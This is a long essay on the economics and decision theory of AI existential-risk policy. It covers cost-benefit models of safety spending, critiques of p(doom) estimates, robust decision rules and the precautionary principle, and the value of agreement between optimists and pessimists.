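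The full model uses almost the same curve as the spending formula above, except that spending can remove only part of the risk, which is half in the baseline. Spending a whole year's output removes half of that removable part, reducing the risk from 1% to 0.75%, as Jones put it in slides from August 2025. These assumptions were chosen to span a wide range and are not based on data.

| Case | Best spending, share of output per year |
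|---|---|
| Baseline (1% risk, ten years) | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's output removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Danger lies 20 years ahead | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

When protection is very effective, the best budget falls below the baseline because less money is needed. Jones gives no weight to people who are not yet alive, except in the last case.

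Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The risk varied from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best budget averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33%, because the risk was tiny or the spending did too little to reduce it. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with a best budget of zero fell to 12.8%.

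### A problem with the units

The baseline result fails the break-even test. Spending 15.8% of $56,000 every year for ten years costs about $88,000 per person. That lowers the risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. By Jones's own figures, removing all the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's output, yet the baseline budget adds up to 158% of a year's output and removes only two-thirds of that risk.

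The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model expresses spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years' income, and it treats the two units as equal. Life therefore counts for ten times too much relative to the cost. Jones's rough calculation spreads the $100,000 over the years of danger, but the model leaves out that step.

In the cases with a ten-year period, each budget is actually right for a risk ten times as large as the one it was matched with. The 15.8% budget is right for someone who puts the risk at 10%, and the 8.3% budget for someone who puts it at 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. For the pessimist, who puts the risk at 30%, the corrected model gives a budget of about 27% of output a year. The optimist should spend nothing, since spending is worthwhile only above a risk of about 2.4%. The random runs have the same flaw,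 so zero must be the best budget in well over a third of them.

This matters for the insurance argument because its supporters often present a 1% chance of disaster as an easy case. In January 2026 Jones was still recommending spending at least 1% of output, more than $310 billion a year, and told Gilson that even a 1% probability would justify economically large action. Jones's chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI* also concludes that spending at least 1% is justified in most scenarios. With the units corrected, that conclusion holds for people near the middle of the expert range, but for the optimist it depends on protection being cheaper than Jones assumes. Jones's assumptions correspond to a k of about $124,000, with half the risk impossible to remove at any level of spending. With k at $50,000 and all the risk removable, the optimist was willing to spend $35,000.

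The case for spending the first $100 billion is much stronger than the case for spending the first trillion, whatever one's P(doom). In slides, Jones calls $100 billion, a third of 1% of American output, straightforward to justify. Spending that once would come to about $290 per American, and the optimist should support it if it removes at least 0.3% of the risk. On Jones's curve, it would remove only 0.12%. But the curve doesn't allow for a few unusually good early projects, and some of these probably remain unfunded because governments now spend so little on the problem.

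### How much risk to accept, and what to pay to avoid it

Jones assumes that AI is coming and asks what to spend on making it safer. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also ask whether to build it. They imagine a benevolent planner deciding whether to build transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people can. If the planner refuses, the economy keeps growing at 1.75% a year. If the planner goes ahead and AI takes over the main decisions, an AI with the right goals raises growth to as much as 30% a year forever, while one with the wrong goals causes human extinction at once.

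The highest extinction risk the planner would accept depends mostly on the planner's risk aversion, which economists measure with a coefficient of relative risk aversion. A coefficient of 1 gives the logarithmic utility of the householder who insured against fire. These are the results with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the yearly rate at which the planner marks down future well-being:

| Relative risk aversion | Highest extinction risk accepted |
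|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5, which they consider realistic, and arrive at an acceptable risk of 0.28%. At that coefficient, raising the promised growth rate from 5% to 40% raises the acceptable risk only from 0.11% to 0.30%. The acceptable risk changes greatly between coefficients of 1 and 1.5 because utility has a ceiling only when the coefficient is above 1.

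The 0.28% also depends on a less obvious assumption about how close people already are to that ceiling. The published results imply that average consumption today is about 47,000 times the minimum needed for survival, which would mean a person could live on roughly a dollar a year. At a coefficient of 1.5, this puts people today at 99.5% of the ceiling. Even unlimited wealth could then improve their lives by only half a percent, so a sensible planner would accept little risk to get it. If survival costs $1,000 a year instead, people today are at about 85% of the ceiling and the acceptable risk rises to about 9%.

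Suppose the optimist and the pessimist apply their credences to the risk from an AI takeover. If the limit on acceptable risk is 0.28%, both would refuse to build the AI. If it is 9%, the optimist would build it and the pessimist wouldn't. If it is 45%, the limit from logarithmic utility, both would build it. As with the break-even probability, whether they agree depends on where the limit falls relative to their credences, and a technical choice about the cost of survival can move it from below the optimist's credence to above it.

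Growiec and Prettner also ask what the planner would pay to remove the risk if nobody could stop AI development. They use a coefficient of 1 because at higher values the planner would give up almost everything. The planner would pay 87.5% of consumption every year forever to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. In a case with very low risks, there is a 1% chance that the AI has the wrong goals from the start and a 1% chance that an AI with good goals goes wrong later and causes extinction after 50 years. The planner would still pay at least 10% of consumption a year, and about 25% with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate.

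In an economy growing at 30% a year, giving up 25% of consumption is a smaller sacrifice than it seems, because it leaves people with the living standard they would have had about a year earlier. The same share would be much harder to give up in today's economy.

Growiec and Prettner describe this as the case of Yann LeCun, whose estimate they place at the very bottom of the expert range. That is misleading, because the two 1% chances, which together give a risk of about 2%, apply only after an AI takeover. LeCun's overall figure, in the list they use, is below 0.01%, because a takeover is itself very unlikely on this view. A risk of 0.01% would justify paying only about 0.2% of consumption a year. For the United States that is nearly $40 billion, still far more than the $50 million the whole world spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, by one estimate they cite.

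All these payments assume that the policy removes the whole risk (e = 1). They are the most that a perfect policy would be worth, and a real policy would be worth much less. If the spending removed only a tenth of the 2% risk, the planner would pay about 3% of consumption instead of 25%. If some useful projects lack funding, Growiec and Prettner have good reason to say that the world underinvests in AI safety. But their percentages can't show how large the budget should be, because they don't measure what the money would achieve.

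### Objections

Some economists doubt that a society values its own survival at $10 million per person. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's work, tested this with asteroids. The United States has paid to track dangerous asteroids and, in a 2022 mission, to change the path of a harmless one. Chevalier estimates generously that this cost $3 billion and lowered the chance of an impact wiping out the American population by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. With 340 million Americans, that is about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the value Jones uses for the end of the ten-year period. At that value, the policy that costs 1% of output and removes a tenth of the risk breaks even when the chance of disaster is 11.5%, so the optimist refuses it.

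However, Congress's spending on asteroid defence is weak evidence of what survival is worth. Chevalier suggests that the public may be bad at judging small probabilities. The low spending does not seem to reflect indifference, since only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Chevalier also accepts Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk from AI.

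In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same thing as the death of every individual. Someone who cares about future generations will think extinction is much worse. Others might think it less bad than the sum of the deaths, since nobody would be left to grieve. Changing L lets the formula represent either view, but people who disagree about L are in the same position as people who disagree about p.

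Chevalier also worries about free riding. If American spending makes AI safer, other countries benefit too, so they may leave Americans to pay for it. The $8,600 calculation counts only American lives, so the policy could be worth its cost to Americans even if no other country contributed. It would be worse if other countries responded to American restraint by taking more risks, which would lower e, perhaps by a lot.

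Gans raises a more practical objection in *I think we will be ok*, arguing that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. Lashkari similarly notes that most of the leading proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI develops. Gans overstates the case, since better security against theft and research into controlling AI systems need not slow development much. But for policies that do slow AI, C has to include the medicines, income and other benefits that people would receive later or not at all. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely and expects large benefits from AI will have a low p and a high C, and both count against such policies.

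More research could narrow some of these disagreements. Lashkari points out that information about the danger will arrive while AI is being adopted, which a one-time decision does not take into account. Lashkari also asks whether a planner who cannot settle on a single probability should maximise expected utility at all. The planner could instead choose the policy with the best result under the least favourable probability that they take seriously.

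## Choosing a policy without agreed probabilities

Some critics go further than Lashkari and want governments to keep estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe out of policy altogether. The best known are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to change society over decades, much as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they reject cost-benefit calculations that rely on such estimates. They argue that nobody knows the probability well enough, and that it is also unclear whether some of the policies would help or do harm.

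### The case against the estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor gave their reasons in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Most risk estimates come from past frequencies. Car insurers count accidents among similar drivers, and their estimate might vary by only 20% or so depending on which drivers they count as similar. Nobody has a comparable set of cases for human extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Deaths that AI has already caused are no better a guide. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, expects that extrapolating from them would give a very low chance of extinction that applied only to current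 systems, when the worry is about future ones.

A precise model can sometimes make up for missing cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from those. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. The danger from AI depends on future inventions and political decisions, for which no such model exists. A commenter on the 2024 essay added that astronomers can calculate what the asteroid risk would be if people did nothing about it. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as a normal part of making them useful.

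Without past cases or a model, forecasters rely on judgement, and their estimates differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

Track records don't show which forecaster to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answered different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, each would need to make about 100 million forecasts before the first was 95% likely to have the better score on a standard scoring rule. This is mainly because one forecaster may get luckier questions than the other. If both answered the same questions,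 roughly 100,000 would be enough, but about 1,000 of those would have to be about events with less than a 1% chance. Nobody has a record like that for anything resembling an AI catastrophe.

The objection is also political. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who bans the open release of AI models has to explain to the companies the ban hurts why the risk is 10% rather than 0.01%. This objection is stronger against bans and licences than against research spending, which doesn't restrict anyone's freedom.

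### Whether every choice implies a probability

The usual reply is that governments cannot avoid probabilities by declining to state them. Someone who votes against a policy with a break-even probability of 0.5% acts as a person with a credence below 0.5% would. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, applies this to the critics. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and they want policies that suit a range of risk estimates. Hickman asks how large the increase would be and what range they mean. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to giving a number. When the head of the US Federal Trade Commission described a P(doom) of 15% as optimistic, they wrote that it was about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call optimistic, which implies that the highest such figure is about 0.015%.

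Mistakes are also easier to find in stated probabilities than in words like "negligible", as one of Hickman's own examples unintentionally shows. An imagined sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that cuts American power for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already puts the risk of extinction at one in 100,000 or more, at least ten times the original estimate.

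Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, also points to its record on the invasion of Ukraine. The site's users gave a Russian invasion before 2023 a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and 70% on February 11, 2022, when some newspapers were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on February 24. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works in geopolitics, where, unlike with human extinction, forecasters can learn from earlier crises and soon find out whether they were right.

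Any single choice implies a probability, but a person's refusal of a policy doesn't reveal how likely they think disaster is, because they may doubt that the policy works. A government may also be unable to justify to its citizens the probability that its choices imply. Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on these particular probabilities of disaster, though they say they have no objection in principle to putting probabilities on unique events.

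Another commenter on their essay found a more serious weakness. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI development would increase it.

### Policies for more than one future

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is robustness, meaning a preference for policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They don't think the two camps can simply split the difference, because limiting access to powerful AI might contain a superintelligence but would also concentrate power. Instead they recommend resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb shocks and limit harm. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures into four groups and call the first three "no regret":

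| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Protecting society's foundations | A free press, fair labour markets |
| Building knowledge and institutions | Research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers, technical experts in government |
| Defences useful in any future | Early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers |
| Spreading AI more widely | Open models, competition between AI companies, several regulators instead of one |

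The fourth group would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor still recommend it, cautiously and for now, as long as governments are ready to change course. They also want governments to reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Their principle of robustness doesn't support this combination, because they say that both spreading AI and nonproliferation could do harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They can prefer spreading AI only because they think an uncontrollable superintelligence is unlikely, which is a judgement about probability. The principle works much better for the first three groups.

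Resilience has since become a popular idea. According to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026), British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year, and the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) calls for resilience to be at the core of national AI strategy. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) calls resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and says that aligning AI systems with human aims is only one part of what is needed.

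### Four rules applied to one example

"Robust" can mean several things, and its different meanings lead to different policies. Suppose the optimist and the pessimist must choose among four policies. The future may be ordinary, with AI staying under control, or dangerous, with AI doing catastrophic harm. The optimist and the pessimist agree on the value of each policy in each future and disagree only about the chance of the dangerous one. Doing nothing in an ordinary future has a value of zero. The numbers are invented.

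| Policy | Ordinary future | Dangerous future | Optimist's expected value (1%) | Pessimist's expected value (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −100 | −1.0 | −30.0 |
| Transparency and audits | +1 | −95 | +0.04 | −27.8 |
| Licensing | −10 | −40 | −10.3 | −19.0 |
| Support for open models | +5 | −120 | +3.75 | −32.5 |

The optimist's first choice is open models and the pessimist's is licensing, and each ranks the other's first choice last. Both prefer transparency to doing nothing, but it would come first only for someone with a credence between about 13.8% and 16.7%. The average of the optimist's and pessimist's credences, 15.5%, falls within that range, so they would choose transparency if they agreed to use the average.

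**Dominance.** One policy dominates another if it is at least as good in every future and better in at least one. Transparency dominates doing nothing, so anyone who accepts the table should prefer it, whatever their credence. This is the strictest sense of "no regret", but a small change in the table can remove it. If transparency lost one unit in an ordinary future instead of gaining one, only people with a credence above 16.7% would prefer it to doing nothing, and the optimist would reject it. Dominance also doesn't rank transparency, licensing and open models against one another.

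Under the **maximin** rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, people choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −40 for licensing and −95 for transparency, so they choose licensing.

**Minimax regret.** Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed choosing the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best policy for that future.

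| Policy | Regret in ordinary future | Regret in dangerous future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 60 | 60 |
| Transparency and audits | 4 | 55 | 55 |
| Licensing | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Support for open models | 0 | 80 | 80 |

Licensing is also the choice under minimax regret, but this rule is more sensitive to the harm licensing does in an ordinary future. Under maximin, people would still choose licensing if that harm were 94 units, since −94 is better than −95. Under minimax regret, they would switch to transparency once the harm passed 50 units.

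Minimax regret has its own oddity, because an option nobody adopts can change the result. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme to speed up AI, worth +80 in an ordinary future and −200 in a dangerous one. Its largest regret is 160, so the rule ranks it last. But adding it raises the largest regret for licensing to 90, because licensing is now compared with the programme's +80 in an ordinary future. The largest regret for transparency is only 79, so the rule now chooses transparency instead of licensing.

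The economist Truman Bewley suggested in 1986 that people who hold a range of credences should leave the status quo only for something better on every credence in that range. If the range runs from 1% to 30% and the status quo is doing nothing, this rule permits only transparency, because licensing is no better than doing nothing at 1% and open models are no better at 30%.

Of the four rules, Bewley's is the closest to the insurance argument, because it approves a change only if the optimist and the pessimist would both accept it. Few changes meet that condition, so the result depends heavily on a country's existing policy. If the government already supported open models, the optimist would lose by a switch to transparency (from 3.75 to 0.04), so the rule would keep open models even though the pessimist considers them the worst option.

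Regret gives a different answer if people compare expected values across the range of credences instead of outcomes across the two futures. The optimist thinks licensing is about 14 units worse than the best policy, and the pessimist thinks the same of open models, to within a unit. Transparency is at most 8.8 units worse than the best policy for both of them, so it has the smallest maximum regret. The "robust" policy is therefore licensing if the aim is to guard against the worst future, and transparency if the aim is to guard against the widest disagreement.

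The optimist has a reason to distrust maximin and the first version of minimax regret. Both ignore how unlikely the dangerous future is, and that is where the values in the table differ most. Choosing without probabilities is therefore not neutral between the two people, and in this example it gives the pessimist their first choice and the optimist their last.

### Robust decision making

Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed a more elaborate method called robust decision making. Lempert and Popper trace it to the early 1990s, when they were working separately on climate change and on eastern Europe's move to market economies. A RAND colleague, Steve Bankes, was asking how imperfect computer models could still inform decisions. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) explains that Bankes distinguished between building one model meant to match reality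 and exploring many plausible models to see how the conclusions change. The second approach became the basis of the method, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003).

The method is meant for deep uncertainty, which RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) defines as a situation in which people do not know or agree on how actions, consequences and probabilities are related. It runs roughly as follows:

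1. **Frame the decision.** The people involved list their goals, the available policies and the facts they are unsure of. In the example, these facts could be the probability of a dangerous future (p) and how well licensing works (q). If q is 1, licensing limits the loss in a dangerous future to 40, as in the table. If q is 0, the loss is 100, as if the government had done nothing.
2. **Test the policies in many futures.** A computer calculates how every policy performs under hundreds or thousands of combinations of these facts, without ranking the combinations by likelihood.
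3. **Look for the conditions in which a policy fails.** Licensing does better than transparency only when p × (6 + 60q) is greater than 11. If licensing works fully, p has to be above 16.7%. If it works half as well, p has to be above 30.6%.
4. **Compare the trade-offs.** Everyone can see what each policy gains in some futures and gives up in others.
5. **Improve the policies and repeat.** The analysts look for a change that would fix a policy's main weakness, and often choose a policy that adapts as new evidence arrives.

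The third step is the most useful to people who disagree. If licensing works only half as well as the table assumes, even the pessimist narrowly prefers transparency, which scores −27.8 to licensing's −28. The optimist may therefore be more likely to persuade the pessimist by questioning how well licensing works than by disputing a P(doom) of 30%. Evidence about licensing is probably also easier to find, since governments already license drugs and nuclear plants.

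Adding futures can also change which policy the simpler rules select. Once the list includes a dangerous future in which licensing fails completely, licensing's worst outcome is −100, and transparency becomes the maximin choice. Licensing is still the minimax regret choice, because in that future it is only 5 units worse than the best policy.

Lempert (2015) lists management of the Colorado river basin and terrorism insurance among the method's uses, and says the computer should help people talk to each other without determining what they conclude. In *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, the philosopher Helgeson (2018) thinks decision theorists could learn from the attention that people using such methods give to setting up a decision. That seems right for AI policy, where much of the argument is about which futures and policies belong in the table.

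The method is harder to apply to AI than to a river. Hydrologists have models that calculate water levels from rainfall and demand, but there is no tested model for estimating the level of risk under an AI licensing law. The applications proposed in 2026 therefore rely on written scenarios and expert ratings.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) uses the method's logic to argue for a public registry of crisis plans. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for responding to a shared set of scenarios, and the registry would be used to look for gaps and conflicts. As in the US Treasury's terrorism exercise, the participants wouldn't need to agree on how likely any scenario is.

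In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) try this approach in more detail. They ask what a government should be able to do in any AI crisis. Britain's experience shows the risk of preparing for a single scenario. An influenza pandemic topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations made no allowance for people who spread Covid-19 without symptoms.

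The team collected scenarios of four kinds: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI. Within each kind, they tried to cover every combination of three either-or features, such as whether anyone intended the harm. They then rated government capabilities against the scenarios by whether each capability would help, how much, what harm it might do to others, and whether anything could replace it. They ranked the capabilities under five decision rules. Under one rule, they counted every scenario in which a capability helps without backfiring. Under another, they counted only the existential scenarios in which it helps and has no substitute.

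Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came out ahead under every rule except one that counted only decisive effects. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%, the highest share. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if the pattern holds, a government could act before deciding how cautious it wants to be.

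The trial is weak evidence for that, as the team largely admits. The team had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The agreement among the rules is also less surprising than it looks, because four of the five set the same minimum for effectiveness, and the exception was the rule with a stricter minimum. The ratings cover emergency responses, which optimists and pessimists have less reason to dispute than licensing or open models.

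Even without explicit probabilities, the choice of scenarios determines how much weight each risk gets when every scenario counts equally, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that American emergency planners once used were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorism too. When several AI scenarios fitted the same combination of features, Mengesha's team kept the more severe one. Their collection also suits rapid AI progress better than slow progress, so an optimist could fairly call it pessimistic.

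Other 2026 proposals have the same aim as this method but don't use its calculations. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster and keeping its options open, whatever course advanced AI takes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises planners to use forecasts to build scenarios rather than treat them as exact probabilities. It adds that preparing for harder scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones. That is plausible for a crisis team or a warning system, but not for licensing in the example, which is the best policy in the dangerous future and the worst in the ordinary one.

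### The precautionary principle

Environmental law has its own rule for acting without agreed probabilities. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Few people would object to that, but it doesn't specify how much precaution is enough. Stronger versions of the rule come close to maximin by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a new technology.

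The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a limited version in 2006, in *A Core Precautionary Principle*. Building on the work of John Rawls, Gardiner argued that maximin is reasonable when three conditions hold together:

- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.

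Narayanan and Kapoor's critique supports the first condition. If nobody should trust the probabilities, the case for maximin is stronger. In the example, maximin leads to licensing, a form of nonproliferation, which Narayanan and Kapoor would reject.

The third condition clearly holds for human extinction. Much of the disagreement will be about the second. Choosing licensing over open models gives up 15 units in an ordinary future. People may well care little about that loss if it means slightly worse consumer software, but not if it means a cancer treatment arrives ten years late. Growiec and Prettner's preferred assumptions satisfy the condition almost completely, since they imply that people today have almost nothing to gain from more wealth. Someone who expects AI to end most diseases would reject those assumptions, and with them the case for maximin.

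Gardiner also required the threats to be realistic, since otherwise anyone following maximin would have to guard against every disaster they could imagine. Governments don't prepare for alien invasions, as Narayanan and Kapoor remark. But deciding which threats are realistic requires a rough judgment of probability, because some must be ruled out as too unlikely. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, whose median estimate was 0.12%, might not agree with the concerned group that an AI catastrophe is realistic.

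Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that caution carries risks as well. A regulator that approves new drugs slowly protects some patients from harmful drugs but leaves others to die waiting for drugs that work. Applied consistently, a strong precautionary principle would rule out both approving a drug and delaying it. Sunstein argued that the principle still seems to offer guidance because people notice some of the risks and overlook others.

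The example has the same weakness. Maximin favours licensing partly because the table has no future in which licensing itself causes a disaster, for instance by helping a small group seize power. If the table included such a future with a value below −95, licensing would lose its advantage under maximin.

Sunstein still thought governments should take special care over catastrophes whose odds they cannot estimate, provided they also weigh the costs and any new dangers that the precautions create. Transparency and audits would probably pass that test. For licensing, officials would have to judge how likely it is to fail or backfire, and optimists and pessimists may disagree about that as much as they do about AI.

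## When agreement for different reasons can be trusted

The optimist put the chance of a dangerous future at 1% and the pessimist put it at 30%, but both preferred transparency and audits to doing nothing. Legislatures often pass laws based on this kind of agreement. But two people can agree on a bad policy, and the risk of that depends on what else they disagree about.

### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing why

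When people agree on what to do but not on why, they have what Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people in legal disputes agree on a result and a narrow explanation for it, and leave the deeper principles alone. If they start to argue about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. For instance, two judges might disagree about whether prison exists to deter crime or to give criminals what they deserve, and still agree that ten years is too long for stealing a bicycle. Sunstein considers these agreements an important source of social stability and a way for people with different beliefs to show each other respect.

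John Rawls wanted more than agreement on particular cases. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he asked how a democracy can hold together when its citizens have opposing religious and philosophical doctrines that they will never give up. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which people with different doctrines accept the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. The alternative is a modus vivendi, or truce, which each side keeps out of self-interest. Rawls thought a truce could not be stable because it depends on a "fortuitous conjunction of contingencies". Two religions may tolerate each other because neither could win a war, but if one grows much stronger, it may start persecuting the other. If both have come to believe that persecution is wrong, a shift in power matters less.

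An AI company and a safety campaigner might both accept disclosure rules because neither has the votes to pass what it would prefer. They are more likely to keep supporting the rules after an election if both also believe that companies owe the public the truth about dangerous products.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed using Sunstein's idea in AI policy. They worried about a split between scholars who study AI's present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who study possible catastrophes from future systems. In their view, an incompletely theorized agreement makes sense when a dispute is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. The dispute over catastrophe seems to meet the first condition, since eight weeks of argument barely narrowed it in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study. The second condition is harder to establish, and Stix and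 Maas admit that others may not share their sense of urgency.

They suggest four areas for cooperation: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules for military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and limits on opaque systems that shape what people see and believe. Scholars can support the same measure for very different reasons. One may want limits on opaque systems because companies use them to exploit customers, while another fears that a future government could use them to make its values permanent.

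Stix and Maas argue that experts have more influence when they act together. They contrast nanotechnology researchers, who quarrelled publicly in 2003, with the scientists who opposed missile defences during the Cold War. The Cold War scientists kept to a few concrete policy goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. A few historical cases can't show that unity caused this influence, but it is plausible that legislators find a divided field easier to ignore.

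However, an early agreement on one policy may end the discussion that would have led both sides to prefer another. Stix and Maas therefore regard such agreements as stopgaps and think the deeper debate has to continue.

### When people disagree only about the odds

If two people value every outcome alike and differ only in their credence in disaster, their agreement is good evidence for a policy. Suppose the policy does better than the alternative by *a* in an ordinary future and by *b* in a dangerous one. Someone with credence p expects an advantage of

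(1 − p) × a + p × b

The expected advantage of one policy over another is a straight line in p, the probability of the dangerous future, so if it is positive at both 1% and 30%, it is positive at every credence in between. Transparency beats doing nothing by 1 in the ordinary future and by 5 in the dangerous one, so its expected advantage is 1.04 for the optimist and 2.2 for the pessimist. At 15.5%, the average of their credences, it is 1.62. An official would choose transparency over doing nothing however the official weighted the two credences.

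The guarantee holds only for probabilities between their two estimates. If the true probability of disaster were far below 1%, a policy they both supported could still waste money.

People can also agree on something false because each of them knows only part of the evidence. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, gives an example with an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Each then says whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who has drawn a white ball will say odd, because the other person probably drew a black one. If both say odd, both must have drawn white, so the total is two, which is even. Both reasoned correctly from what they knew, but their unanimous answer was wrong, and they would have corrected it if they had heard each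 other's answers first.

Something similar could happen with AI. Two companies might each see one strange failure in testing, dismiss it as a fluke and oppose new safety rules, even though knowing about both failures would have alarmed them. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) argues that a planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to look for agreement also knows enough to pool their private information. Private information probably explains little of the disagreement in the 2023 study, but it could matter much more among AI companies, which keep many of their test results secret.

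### When people also want different things

Economists often rely on the Pareto principle, according to which society should prefer one option to another if everyone in it does. Mongin thought this principle too broad because it applies whatever people's reasons are. He called agreement "spurious unanimity" when it exists only because people's differing beliefs and values cancel out.

In Mongin's main example, a poor country with old traditions is deciding whether to build a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some citizens want the old way of life to end, and they expect the bridge to end it by bringing in foreign goods and habits. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but one group is bound to be disappointed. Mongin concludes that an international organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to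 pay for the bridge. The agreement isn't a reason to refuse either.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, reduce the problem to two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. For each man, winning is worth 1, losing (and dying) is worth −5, and not fighting is worth 0. A man will fight if he is more than 83.3% sure of winning. If both are 90% sure, each expects to gain

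0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4

The duellists' beliefs cannot both be right, because their two chances of winning add up to 180%. Averaging their beliefs gives each man an even chance of winning and an expected loss of 2. Averaging did no harm when the optimist and the pessimist agreed on transparency, because the same straight line described the policy's advantage for both, whereas each duellist has his own line and the two slope in opposite directions.

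Gilboa and his co-authors say that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, though they don't say that anyone should stop it. They restrict the Pareto principle to choices where everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. They then prove that a society following this restricted principle must use one weighted combination of its members' values and another of their beliefs.

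Spurious unanimity can also arise over the rules for making decisions. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment both want it to need a two-thirds majority, because each group believes that more than two-thirds of voters are on its side.

### The no-betting condition

Requiring everyone to agree on the probabilities would rule out too much, including most cooperation between optimists and pessimists about AI. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) propose a weaker test. Everyone affected by a change must prefer it given their own beliefs, and there must also be some single belief under which they would all prefer it.

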